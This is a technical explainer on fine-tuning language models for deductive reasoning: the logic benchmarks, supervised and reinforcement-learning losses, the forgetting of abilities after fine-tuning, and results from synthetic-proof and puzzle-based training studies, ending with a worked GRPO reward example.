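# Fine-Tuning Language Models for Logical Reasoning, and the Limits Set by Catastrophic Forgetting

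## What logical reasoning, fine-tuning and forgetting mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already had one long round of training and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Since about 2020, researchers have used it to make models better at logic, with proofs and puzzles that computer programs can generate in any quantity. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that the model's other abilities depend on, so a model may become better at deduction and worse at programming or recalling facts. A large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Psychologists first described it around 1989, in networks far smaller than today's.

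### What counts as logical reasoning

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from induction (every swan so far has been white, so all swans are white), abduction (the street is wet, so it has probably rained) and reasoning by analogy. Research on fine-tuning for logic deals mostly with deduction because a deductive question has a definite answer, which a computer can often work out and check.

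The questions come in two main forms, which *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li et al., 2025) uses to organise the field's tests. In one form, the model reads some premises and a statement, then decides whether the premises prove the statement, contradict it or leave it open. The usual labels are true, false and unknown. In one of the paper's examples, the premises are that nails are made of iron, that anything made of iron is metal, and that metals conduct electricity. The statement to judge is that nails cannot conduct electricity.

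1. Nails are made of iron, and whatever is made of iron is metal. So nails are metal.
2. Nails are metal, and metals conduct electricity. So nails conduct electricity.
3. The statement denies what step 2 established. So it is false.

Steps 1 and 2 both use modus ponens, the rule that G follows from F and "if F then G". The original example also contains a premise about insulators that isn't needed for the answer, and a model has to learn to ignore such premises.

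Suppose the statement had been "nails rust". Everyone knows that iron rusts, but none of the premises concerns rust, so the right label is "unknown". Tests differ in how they label statements that cannot be proved. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) uses both a closed-world assumption, under which such statements count as false, and an open-world assumption, under which they count as unknown.

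The rust example also illustrates the difference between logic and knowledge. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, stress that a step is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whatever the facts are. If a Foo star exists, and its existence implies that a Bar star exists, then a Bar star exists. This conclusion follows even if we don't know what either star is. A model that answers the question about nails correctly may have reasoned, or it may have read that nails conduct electricity, but it can't rely on such knowledge to answer a question about Foo stars.

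In the other main form of question, the model has to find the option that meets every constraint. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about a football coach. Exactly one of players V and X must be on the field. V is off only if U is off. If W is on, X is on. If Y and Z are both on, W is on. If U and Z are on the field, which arrangement of the other players meets all four constraints?

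Since U is on, V must be on, so X must be off. X must be on whenever W is, so with X off, W must be off too (logicians call this inference contraposition). Without W, the players Y and Z cannot both be on, and Z already is, so Y is off. The correct option is the one with V on and Y off. No step is harder than those about the nails, but each depends on the one before, so one mistake makes the answer wrong.

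Cheng and colleagues also require that a model's answers not contradict one another, which no single question can test. Their example is Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings.

### The main tests

Six tests recur in this research. They differ in who wrote the questions, and that affects what a high score on them means.

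ProofWriter grew out of an earlier collection called RuleTaker, which Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built entirely by program. The program invents a small theory of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, derives everything that follows from it, picks some provable and some unprovable statements as questions, and turns the whole into English by template ("If someone is young and round then they are kind"). Tafjord and colleagues added the open-world version with its "unknown" label and supplied the proofs, of up to five steps. (They also gave the name ProofWriter to the model that they trained on this material.)

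*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has the same three labels, but people with training in computer science wrote it. It contains 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, and pairs the sentences with formulas in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". A logic engine checked the labels. In one story, there are six types of wild turkey. Tom is a wild turkey and the premises rule out five types for him, so he belongs to the sixth. Whether Joey is a wild turkey is unknown, because the premises don't settle it.

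LogiQA has 8,678 four-option questions from China's national civil service examination, translated into English. ReClor has 6,138 four-option questions, mostly from past papers of the GMAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. Many ReClor questions involve finding the flaw in an argument or a fact that would weaken it, which takes less strict reasoning than proof. According to the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues, AR-LSAT has 2,064 five-option LSAT questions about ordering, grouping or allocating things under constraints.

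Knights and Knaves puzzles are set on an island where every islander is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out who is which from what the islanders say. Suppose A says that A and B are both knaves. A cannot be a knight, because a knight would then be lying. So A is a knave and the statement is false, which means B is a knight. A program can generate an unlimited number of these puzzles, make them harder by adding islanders, and check answers automatically, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning.

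Computer-generated questions isolate deduction, but their language is very limited. Schoelkopf and colleagues counted 101 distinct words and fewer than 50 distinct sentence structures in RuleTaker, so a model could do well on it and still fail on ordinary prose. Examination questions use natural language, but they mix deduction with other kinds of reasoning, and their human authors can leave clues to the answer in the wording. In *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for such clues by training models on the four answer options alone, without the passage or the question. They put the test questions that these models could still answer correctly into an "easy" set and the rest into a "hard" one. The best models of the time, when given the passage and question as well, did very well on the easy set but scored close to chance on the hard one, while graduate students did about equally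 well on both.

The first scores on these tests are now out of date. In 2020 the best model that Liu and colleagues tried on LogiQA got 35% right, where guessing gives 25% and postgraduate students averaged 86%. Cheng and colleagues cite a FOLIO score of 33.63%, against 33.33% for guessing, for LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Both results predate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps, before they answer. The tests are still in use, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes LogiQA.

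### How training changes a model

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This objective is not specific to logic. Any training after pretraining is called post-training, and the two kinds relevant here are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). For both, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning being discussed, and it may already have had other post-training.

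In SFT the model learns to reproduce given answers. A person, a program or another model may have written them. Training adjusts the weights so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

SFT loss = −E[log π(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt, such as a set of premises and a question, and y is the answer given for it in the training data. π is the model, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces exactly y given x. E is the average over the training data. The loss on an example is 0 if the model gives y a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability is 1/2, and 4.6 if it is 1/100 (using natural logarithms). Since the model generates text one token at a time, log π(y|x) is a sum with one term for each token of y. When y contains a whole proof, training therefore corrects the model at every token of every step, even where the model's own, different proof would have been just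 as good.

In RL the model writes the answers itself, and training makes those that score well more likely. For logic puzzles the score is usually a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer, with no human judge. The simplest family of methods, policy gradients, uses this loss:

RL loss = −E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)]

The formula is the same except for two changes. The average is now over answers y that the model has just produced, and each answer has a weight A(x,y), the advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model answers a puzzle four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward minus this mean, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training therefore raises the probability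 of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give this pair of formulas in *RL's Razor* and point out both changes. A model's policy is its way of answering, and on-policy data is text that the model itself has just produced. RL trains on such data, whereas ordinary SFT trains on text from elsewhere, which the model might rarely have written itself. RL also uses wrong answers to train the model away from them, which SFT does not do.

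Either method can train all of the model's weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or only a small number of added weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them.

One more quantity belongs here, because much of the later argument about forgetting rests on it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π₀ for the base model and π for the fine-tuned one, its value for a prompt x is:

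KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's old and new probabilities, weighted by the old probability. If fine-tuning has changed nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the base model answered "true" or "false" with equal probability and the fine-tuned model answers "true" nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.51. It grows without limit as the fine-tuned model's probability for "false" approaches zero. The order of the two models also matters, and exchanging π and π₀ in this example gives about 0.37. Long answers have too many possible values of y to list, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples.

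### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. The figures here come from French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* ("connectionist" was psychologists' usual word for neural networks). McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums involving two. Within five rounds, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right.

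People forget more gradually than these networks do. In a 1959 study, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost the old pairs rapidly. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a series of other networks. He tried several remedies, including giving a network some prior learning, but none solved the problem.

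French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the way a neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Sharing weights lets the network generalise, because what it learns from one example affects its response to similar ones, but it also means that new training disturbs old knowledge. He describes every possible setting of the weights as a point in a landscape. Training on one task moves the network to a point where it performs that task well. When the network is then trained on a second task, it moves to a point that suits the new task, and nothing in the procedure keeps that point suitable for the first. The landscape also has cliffs, where even a small change in the weights ruins what the network had learned.

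Any system that learns faces some version of this problem, which researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. It must take in new information without disrupting the old. A lookup table is perfectly stable, because adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but it can return only what has been stored in it. The networks of 1989 were near the other extreme, where new learning disrupts old.

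Two other early findings bear on language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost, and often it took hardly any time. A score of zero can therefore mean that the network has lost an ability, or only that it no longer shows that ability when tested. French adds that later work found cases where the network could not relearn so quickly. McRae and Hetherington found that if they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, catastrophic interference disappeared from its later learning in that domain. A pretrained language model is much closer to that network than to McCloskey and Cohen's, so one cannot assume that the 1989 figures apply to it.

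The modern test for forgetting is also broader. Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, fine-tune a model on one new task, then test it on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, and count any drop as forgetting. By that standard, forgetting remains a problem, though the amount varies greatly with the training method.

### Why anyone trains models on logic

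The usual argument for training language models on program-generated proofs is that their pretraining text contains few good examples of reasoning. Morishita and colleagues argue that this shortage is part of why models reason poorly. Most of the text is written by people, who tend to think by reflex, and online debates are full of fallacies. Rigorous deductions with several explicit steps are rare. If the shortage is the problem, training on hundreds of thousands of correct proofs should help.

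They add that a person who sees a few instances of modus ponens about the Earth and its mass will grasp that the rule applies to anything, but a model may not, because the same instances also fit a narrower rule that works only when the Earth is involved. The training samples should therefore apply the rule to arbitrary content, such as Foo stars, until the narrower rules no longer fit.

This diagnosis is plausible but not yet confirmed. Morishita and colleagues write cautiously that poor reasoning "can stem from" the shortage. Cheng and colleagues repeat the point in their survey but cite Morishita and colleagues for it, so the survey is not independent evidence. The argument also dates from 2024, before training models on their own checked reasoning became as common as it is now. Even if a lack of practice is the cause, practice on templated proofs may not carry over to reasoning about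 a contract or a medical history.

Cheng and colleagues sort the ways of improving a model's logical answers into three routes. On the solver route, the model translates the problem into formal symbols and a separate logic program does the deducing. On the prompt route, the user's instructions lead the model to reason in explicit steps, and the weights stay the same. The third route, fine-tuning, changes the model itself by training it on deductions or on examples that spell out the reasoning. Fine-tuning is attractive because the skill would then be available on every question, without special instructions or a translation step that could go wrong. Forgetting is a particular concern for this route because the other two don't have to change the weights.

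Training on logic may carry its own risk of forgetting. Morishita and colleagues argue that the best training material consists of invented facts, and they found it critically important to combine the training with a method for preventing forgetting, probably because the invented facts would otherwise displace real ones. A higher score on ProofWriter after training on ProofWriter is therefore very limited evidence. Researchers have to establish how large the gain is, whether it extends to problems unlike those in the training set, and what the model can no longer do.

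## Supervised training on computer-generated proofs

Writing proofs by hand is slow, so researchers who fine-tune models on deduction usually have a program write them. The programs differ in their deduction rules and in how they turn formulas into English, and both differences affect what a model learns.

### How a program writes a training example

*Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) presents Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), a generator that works in five stages.

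1. It draws a proof tree. The program picks a deduction rule at random and puts the rule's conclusion at the root and its premises on the branches. It can extend the tree forwards, with a rule that takes the current conclusion as a premise, or backwards, with a rule that would prove one of the existing premises.
2. It fills the tree with formulas, each combining up to three simple statements with "and", "or" and "not".
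3. It adds distractors, which are formulas that resemble the real premises but play no part in the proof.
4. It turns each formula into English. It picks a template at random, such as "If A, then B" or "A leads to B", and fills it with random words.
5. It sets the question. For the label "proved", the hypothesis is the statement at the root. For "disproved", it is the negation of that statement. For "unknown", the program deletes some of the premises so that the proof no longer works.

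Suppose the program has drawn a tree with three steps. A and "if A then B" give B. B and C together give "B and C". That and "if B and C, then D" give D. With random words filled in, the model might see these facts:

1. The kettle is loyal.
2. If the kettle is loyal, the tariff melts.
3. The orchard is nocturnal.
4. The tariff melting and the orchard being nocturnal lead to the anvil singing.
5. If the kettle is loyal and the ferry is hollow, the tariff melts.

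The hypothesis is that the anvil sings. The model has to write that the tariff melts (from facts 1 and 2), that the tariff melts and the orchard is nocturnal (adding fact 3), and that the anvil sings (by fact 4). It then adds the label "proved".

Fact 5, the distractor, is adversarial because it looks almost exactly like fact 2 but needs a further condition that no other fact supplies. If the program deletes fact 2, the right label becomes "unknown", but a model that overlooks the condition about the hollow ferry will still answer "proved". General knowledge about kettles and tariffs doesn't help in either case.

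For training, the facts and hypothesis form the prompt x, and the steps and label form the answer y. Morishita et al. (2024) computed the loss only on the answer so that the model would not learn to produce invented facts.

### From RuleTaker to Formal Logic Deduction

RuleTaker's program worked in the opposite order, generating the facts and rules first and the proofs afterwards, so its designers could not directly choose the deduction rules or set the size of a proof. RuleTaker's proofs use only two deduction rules, both of the "if F then G" kind.

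There are infinitely many valid deduction rules, so no finite collection can contain them all. Morishita and colleagues got around this with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1930, which implies that a small set of basic rules, the axioms of first-order logic, can be chained together to reproduce every other valid rule. For example, to get from "if F then G" and "if G then H" to "if F then H", one can assume F, derive G, derive H from G, and conclude that H follows from F. A model that had mastered the axioms could in principle derive the other rules by combining them, although its proofs would be longer.

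They tested the idea on T5, a language model that is small by today's standards, and counted an answer as correct only if both the proof and the label were right. After training on 30,000 examples, T5 solved 92.4% of RuleTaker's problems but only 66.4% of FLD's when proofs had up to three steps. When FLD's proofs had up to eight steps, it solved 37.7%. They attribute this to the number of possible proof trees, which grows roughly as the number of rules raised to the power of the depth. Two rules and three steps give about 8 trees, ten rules and three steps about 1,000, and ten rules and eight steps about 100 million. Even after training on the longer proofs, the model got 95.9% of the one-step problems right, 23.7% of the three-step ones and almost none that needed five steps or more.

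To see whether the skill carried over, they trained T5 on one collection, then gave it 300 examples from another and tested it on that one. The model trained on FLD, which has a wider set of rules than RuleTaker, scored 76.7% on RuleTaker, against 70.1% for T5 with no earlier logic training. Training on RuleTaker did not help with FLD, where the model scored 54.5%, against 54.7% without that training.

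FLD's advantage over RuleTaker disappeared on reasoning closer to ordinary life. EntailmentBank contains human-written proof trees whose steps are looser than formal logic allows. On its easiest task, T5 scored 36.8% without logic training, 39.2% after FLD and 39.4% after RuleTaker. Morishita and colleagues suggest that one everyday inference may correspond to many axiom steps, and the model could not handle long proofs.

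### The four principles of Additional Logic Training

Morishita and colleagues enlarged their FLD collection into FLD×2 for their 2024 project, Additional Logic Training (ALT). They set out four principles for the new collection and gave a reason for each.

To teach models to reason with unknown facts, FLD×2 builds its examples from arbitrary content, using a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, compared with 15,000 in FLD and about 100 in RuleTaker. Arbitrary content should keep a model from learning narrower rules, such as a modus ponens that works only for statements about the Earth.

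*Illogical reasoning.* A model that has often seen H follow from "F and G" and "if F and G, then H" hasn't necessarily learned what to do when only F is given. In preliminary experiments, models often concluded H anyway. Each sample therefore includes up to 20 distractors, many of them adversarial.

*Diverse reasoning rules.* The axioms are enough in theory, but models fail at the long proofs they require. FLD×2 adds well-known derived rules, such as syllogism and contraposition, for a total of about 50. Its proofs have one to eight steps, because real problems also vary in length.

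One principle is to use diverse linguistic expressions, because a model that has only seen "if F then G" may not recognise "F results in G". The team wrote more templates and nested them to produce dozens of wordings for each formula. Their earlier evidence for this principle was weak, since T5 had done as well after training on plain wording as on varied wording.

### What the training improved

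Morishita and colleagues trained two versions of LLaMA-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B). They trained each model on 100,000 samples, using each sample once, in about 390 updates of 256 samples. The samples contained about 0.1 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion in pretraining. The team then tested the models on 31 benchmarks, which excluded the synthetic collections used for training, usually with five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

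| Benchmarks | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Code | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Language inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Common sense and science | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.3 | 65.5 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| All benchmarks | 47.9 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 64.4 |

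The logic group includes FOLIO, LogiQA, ReClor and AR-LSAT, so the gain of about nine points extends to questions that people wrote. The 70B model also improved at abduction, which the training did not cover. Its score on AbductionRules, a test of finding the missing premise, rose from 84.0% to 95.7%. The training also fixed some surprisingly basic mistakes. Before the training, the 70B model had failed to conclude that Jessica is afraid of sheep from premises that included "Jessica is a cat" and "cats are afraid of sheep".

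Language inference means judging whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, often using common sense, such as the knowledge that a woman who is dancing must be moving. Since the training contained only invented facts, the models must have acquired that knowledge in pretraining and combined it with what they learned from the training. Gains also varied within the groups of tests. The 70B model gained ten points on HumanEval, a programming test, and none on SNLI, one of the four inference tests.

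Scores on common sense, science and MMLU barely changed, which is unsurprising because proofs about made-up subjects don't teach facts such as how photosynthesis works. Morishita and colleagues add that some of those questions require comparing several plausible options, which the proofs don't train a model to do.

A comparison with older collections indicates that the content of the proofs matters and that the models learned more than a tidier way of answering. The same training on PARARULE-Plus, an expanded relative of RuleTaker in a similar format, raised the 8B model's overall average only from 47.9 to 48.1. Training on RuleTaker itself raised the average to 50.1, FLD raised it to 51.9, and FLD×2 to 52.0.

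These figures also suggest that most of the benefit was already present in the 2023 version, since FLD×2 beat FLD by only 0.1 points on the 8B model and 0.2 on the 70B. The four principles do not explain why RuleTaker helped and PARARULE-Plus did not, because the two have the same number of rules, range of proof lengths and vocabulary size, according to the team's comparison.

### Which principles mattered

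To test each principle separately, the team made versions of FLD×2 that lacked one feature and trained the 8B model on each.

| Training collection | Logic | Common sense and science | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLD×2 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 52.0 |
| Only 100 words | 52.2 | 59.4 | 51.4 |
| No distractors | 49.9 | 59.3 | 50.6 |
| Only two deduction rules | 50.4 | 59.4 | 50.7 |
| Only one-step proofs | 51.5 | 59.5 | 51.1 |
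| One wording per formula | 52.2 | 59.5 | 51.3 |

Morishita and colleagues conclude that every principle is indispensable. The logic scores support this for distractors and varied rules, and to a lesser extent for longer proofs. But the average logic score did not change when the vocabulary was cut from 100,000 words to 100, or when a single wording was used. This counts against the argument that models need arbitrary content to grasp a rule, although a hundred words filled in at random may already be arbitrary enough.

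The overall averages fall in every row, largely because the common sense and science scores fall by about two points. The drop in those scores is almost the same whichever feature is missing, so it is hard to credit any one principle with preventing it.

The 2023 experiments independently support the distractor result. On problems containing distractors, T5 scored 66.8% when trained with distractors and 56.7% when trained without them. People seldom include irrelevant premises in their arguments, so pretraining text gives models little practice in ignoring them.

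### What happened without protection against forgetting

All the ALT results so far come from runs with Recall Adam, a training procedure that discourages the weights from moving far from their pretrained values. The team also trained both models without it. For this comparison they used PARARULE-Plus instead of FLD×2. These are the scores of the 8B model:

| Benchmarks | Before training | Trained with protection | Trained without protection |
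|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 43.7 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| Code | 35.4 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| Language inference | 65.4 | 65.6 | 57.8 |
| Common sense and science | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, written reasoning, no examples | 36.5 | 36.4 | 6.3 |
| All benchmarks | 47.9 | 48.1 | 43.5 |

After 390 updates on logic without protection against forgetting, the model was worse at logic than before. The 70B model declined less. Its overall average fell from 60.0 to 58.8 and its logic average from 57.4 to 54.3, while its code score rose by two points.

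These figures fit poorly with Morishita and colleagues' explanation that invented facts displace real ones. Scores barely changed on MMLU and the common sense and science group, where facts matter most. They fell on mathematics and language inference, and they fell most on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied and difficult tasks, when the model had to write out its reasoning without an example. PARARULE-Plus also has a vocabulary of at most 100 words, so it contains few invented facts that could displace real ones.

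More likely, the model learned to answer in one narrow way and did so even where it didn't fit. If so, the model might still have had much of the ability it seemed to lose, like the early networks that relearned "forgotten" material almost at once. The experiment cannot establish whether this happened, and it does not show what effect unprotected training on FLD×2 would have had.

### Imitating a solver

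LoGiPT (Feng et al., 2023) also trains a model on correct deductions, but takes them from a logic program called Pyke. The model learns to write Pyke's symbolic steps itself, so, unlike in the solver route, no separate program has to read a translation.

In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared training on symbols with training on ordinary English. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, both already trained to follow instructions. The training data consisted of 9,500 problems from FLD and 3,200 from ProntoQA, another computer-generated collection, with solutions to the same problems written in several styles. The table gives the Llama model's accuracy and, for comparison, that of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that they did not fine-tune.

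| Model | FLD | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 31.7 | 54.7 | 40.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama, LoGiPT | 53.3 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama, English proofs | 67.5 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 99.6 |
| Llama, symbolic proofs | 63.2 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 77.2 | 75.9 | 81.8 | 100 |

The first and last columns show performance on the kinds of problem used in the English and symbolic training proofs. FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval, a collection of multi-step problems, better test how well the training carries over to other kinds of problem. Training on English proofs raised scores by 31 points on Multi-LogiEval but only 2 on FOLIO, where LoGiPT did best. LoGiPT was less reliable on the Qwen model, whose ProntoQA score fell from 90.6% to 52.4%. Zhou and colleagues think English works better overall because pretraining data contains far more of it, whereas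 symbolic training requires models to learn translation and inference together.

Training on symbolic proofs did produce more solutions that kept to one rule per step than training on English. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each step was valid and whether it applied just one rule. Every step was valid in 40.9% of the solutions from the Llama model trained on English, compared with 4.5% for the original model when it had examples to follow. But only 13.0% of the English-trained model's solutions used one rule per step throughout, compared with 24.7% after training on symbolic proofs. The share of solutions without unused steps fell from 17.4% to 8.5% after training on English and to 15.4% after training on symbolic proofs.

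### Training on the rules a model gets wrong

A generator can also target a particular model's weaknesses. *LogicAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with 34 basic rules of logic and expands them to 208 by adding versions with "all" and "some". Its program writes short yes-or-no questions for each rule, finds the rules on which a model does worst, and produces more questions about those. GPT-4 averaged 98% but scored only 68% on one rule about moving "for all" within a sentence.

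LogicAsker fine-tuned the ChatGPT of the time on 5,200 questions covering every rule, and separately on 2,800 covering only the rules the model was weak on. Accuracy on LogicAsker's own questions rose from 77.6% to 99.5% with the larger set and to 97.8% with the smaller one. Training on the weak rules alone therefore achieved nearly as much with about half the data.

Wan and colleagues also report that ChatGPT improved on LogiQA, and take this as evidence that the skill generalises. Its score rose from 40.6% to 41.0% after training on all the rules and to 41.8% after training on the weak ones. On a test of 651 questions, those gains amount to three and eight more correct answers, which could be due to chance. ChatGPT had learned to apply the individual rules almost perfectly but was hardly better at examination questions, where much of the difficulty lies in working out which inference to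 make.

### Learning from ordinary text

Jiao, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Self-supervised Logic-enhanced Training for Large Language Models*, trained LogicLLM on Wikipedia paragraphs instead of formal proofs. They looked for paragraphs that connect two things twice, once in a single sentence and once through a chain of sentences. In their example, one sentence connects a painter directly with Sweden, and others connect him with it through his Norwegian sketches. The model reads one version and has to produce the other. The method is self-supervised, meaning that the answers come from the text and nobody has to label anything.

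A model could do this by recalling the article, so the researchers also made copies in which names from an unrelated article replaced the original ones. Unlike a generated proof, such a pair may be illogical. GPT-4 judged 99.8% of the original pairs consistent but only 71.4% of the altered ones. The latter figure rose to 94.2% when placeholders hid the names.

The gains on ReClor's test questions were modest. LLaMA-13B's score rose from 33.5% to 36.3%, and LLaMA-33B's from 50.3% to 54.4%. FLAN-T5-11B, which had already been trained on many kinds of tasks, rose from 59.9% to 61.1%. But further training on its old tasks alone raised its score to 60.5%, so the logic material accounts for about half of its gain.

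To limit forgetting, Jiao and colleagues filled half of every training batch with ordinary material from the model's earlier training, a technique called replay. The LLaMA models' MMLU scores did not fall, and the two smaller models' scores rose slightly.

Very small training sets can also help. In *Improving Multi-hop Logical Reasoning in Small LMs with LoRA Training*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) trained small models to extract facts from a text, then passed those facts to a set of rules. They report that the trained models did better than untrained ones on multi-hop problems, which need several inferences in a row, even on samples unlike the training data. Because explicit rules did some of the reasoning, this is weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught the models deduction.

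### Models that already reason at length

None of these studies fine-tuned a model that already wrote long chains of thought before answering, so they don't show whether gains like ALT's would persist in such a model. But there is little left to gain on the established tests. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, in its long-reasoning mode, correctly answered 98.3% of 15,133 questions from ReClor and a newer version of LogiQA. Some of those public questions may have been in its pretraining data, but even a perfect method could add less than two points. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 100% on most of the paper's measures of syllogistic reasoning.

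Training on English proofs brought an 8B model closer to DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, but R1, which wasn't trained on these proofs, remained ahead on all four tests. This also supports the conclusion that the benefit of generated proofs is clearest for small models that don't yet reason well.

Training on proofs might still teach a strong model to argue more rigorously, even where its answers hardly improve, because a model can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. When Zhou and colleagues had R1 set out its solutions step by step, GPT-4.1-mini rated every step valid in only 13.1% of them, a far lower share than for the small Llama model trained on English proofs.

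The opposite risk is that imitating someone else's solutions makes a capable model worse, at least for a while. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tracks Qwen2.5-14B-Base as it trains on worked solutions to mathematics problems. In the first 20 steps, its score on MATH500, a mathematics test, fell from 65.7% to 52.9%, and its instruction-following score fell from 49.0% to 29.4%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by less than two points. As in the unprotected ALT run, the model lost far more of its ability to carry out tasks than of its knowledge.

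*SynLogic* (2025) fine-tuned models on generated logic problems using reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The models worked out their own solutions, and a program checked the results. *SynLogic* used about 16,000 problems for a 7B model and 33,000 for a 32B model.

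## Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a program that can check the model's answers, without the correct solutions that supervised training gives the model to copy. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes RL with checkable rewards as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. Most work on this method uses mathematics and code, but a few studies have trained models only on puzzles, which makes it easier to see what practice at logic contributes.

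### One training step

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

1. Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then she is telling the truth, so Oliver is a knave. Both halves of Oliver's statement are now false, and an "if and only if" statement is true whenever its halves agree. A knave would have said something true, which is impossible.
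2. So Zoey is a knave. Her statement is false, which makes Oliver a knight. Both halves of his statement are true, so he is telling the truth, as a knight must.

The model never sees this solution during training. It gets the puzzle, along with instructions to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and writes eight responses. These differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program then scores each response. Correct formatting earns 1 point and incorrect formatting costs 1. The answer earns 2 points if it identifies every islander correctly, costs 1.5 if it gets any of them wrong, and costs 2 if it is missing or unreadable. For this puzzle:

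- "Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight", with the right tags, scores 1 + 2 = 3.
- "Zoey and Oliver are both knaves", with the right tags, scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Being right about Zoey earns nothing.
- A response with no tagged answer that the program can parse scores −1 − 2 = −3.

The next step is to turn the scores into advantages. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this, subtracts the mean reward as in the simplest version, but then also divides by the standard deviation. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, give the formula, where R is a response's reward:

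A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group of four responses contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one that the program cannot parse. The rewards are 3, −0.5, −0.5 and −3, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 2.14. The advantages are 1.52, −0.12, −0.12 and −1.29. This update mostly teaches the model to get the answer right and to use the tags, and it hardly discourages the wrong answers. Wrong answers are discouraged more strongly once every response has the right format. With one right answer and three wrong ones, the advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

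The training program then updates the weights according to these advantages, but it limits how far one update can go. With the setting in *SynLogic*, for example, raising a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its earlier value does not improve the training objective any further. The updated model then attempts new puzzles, and the cycle repeats.

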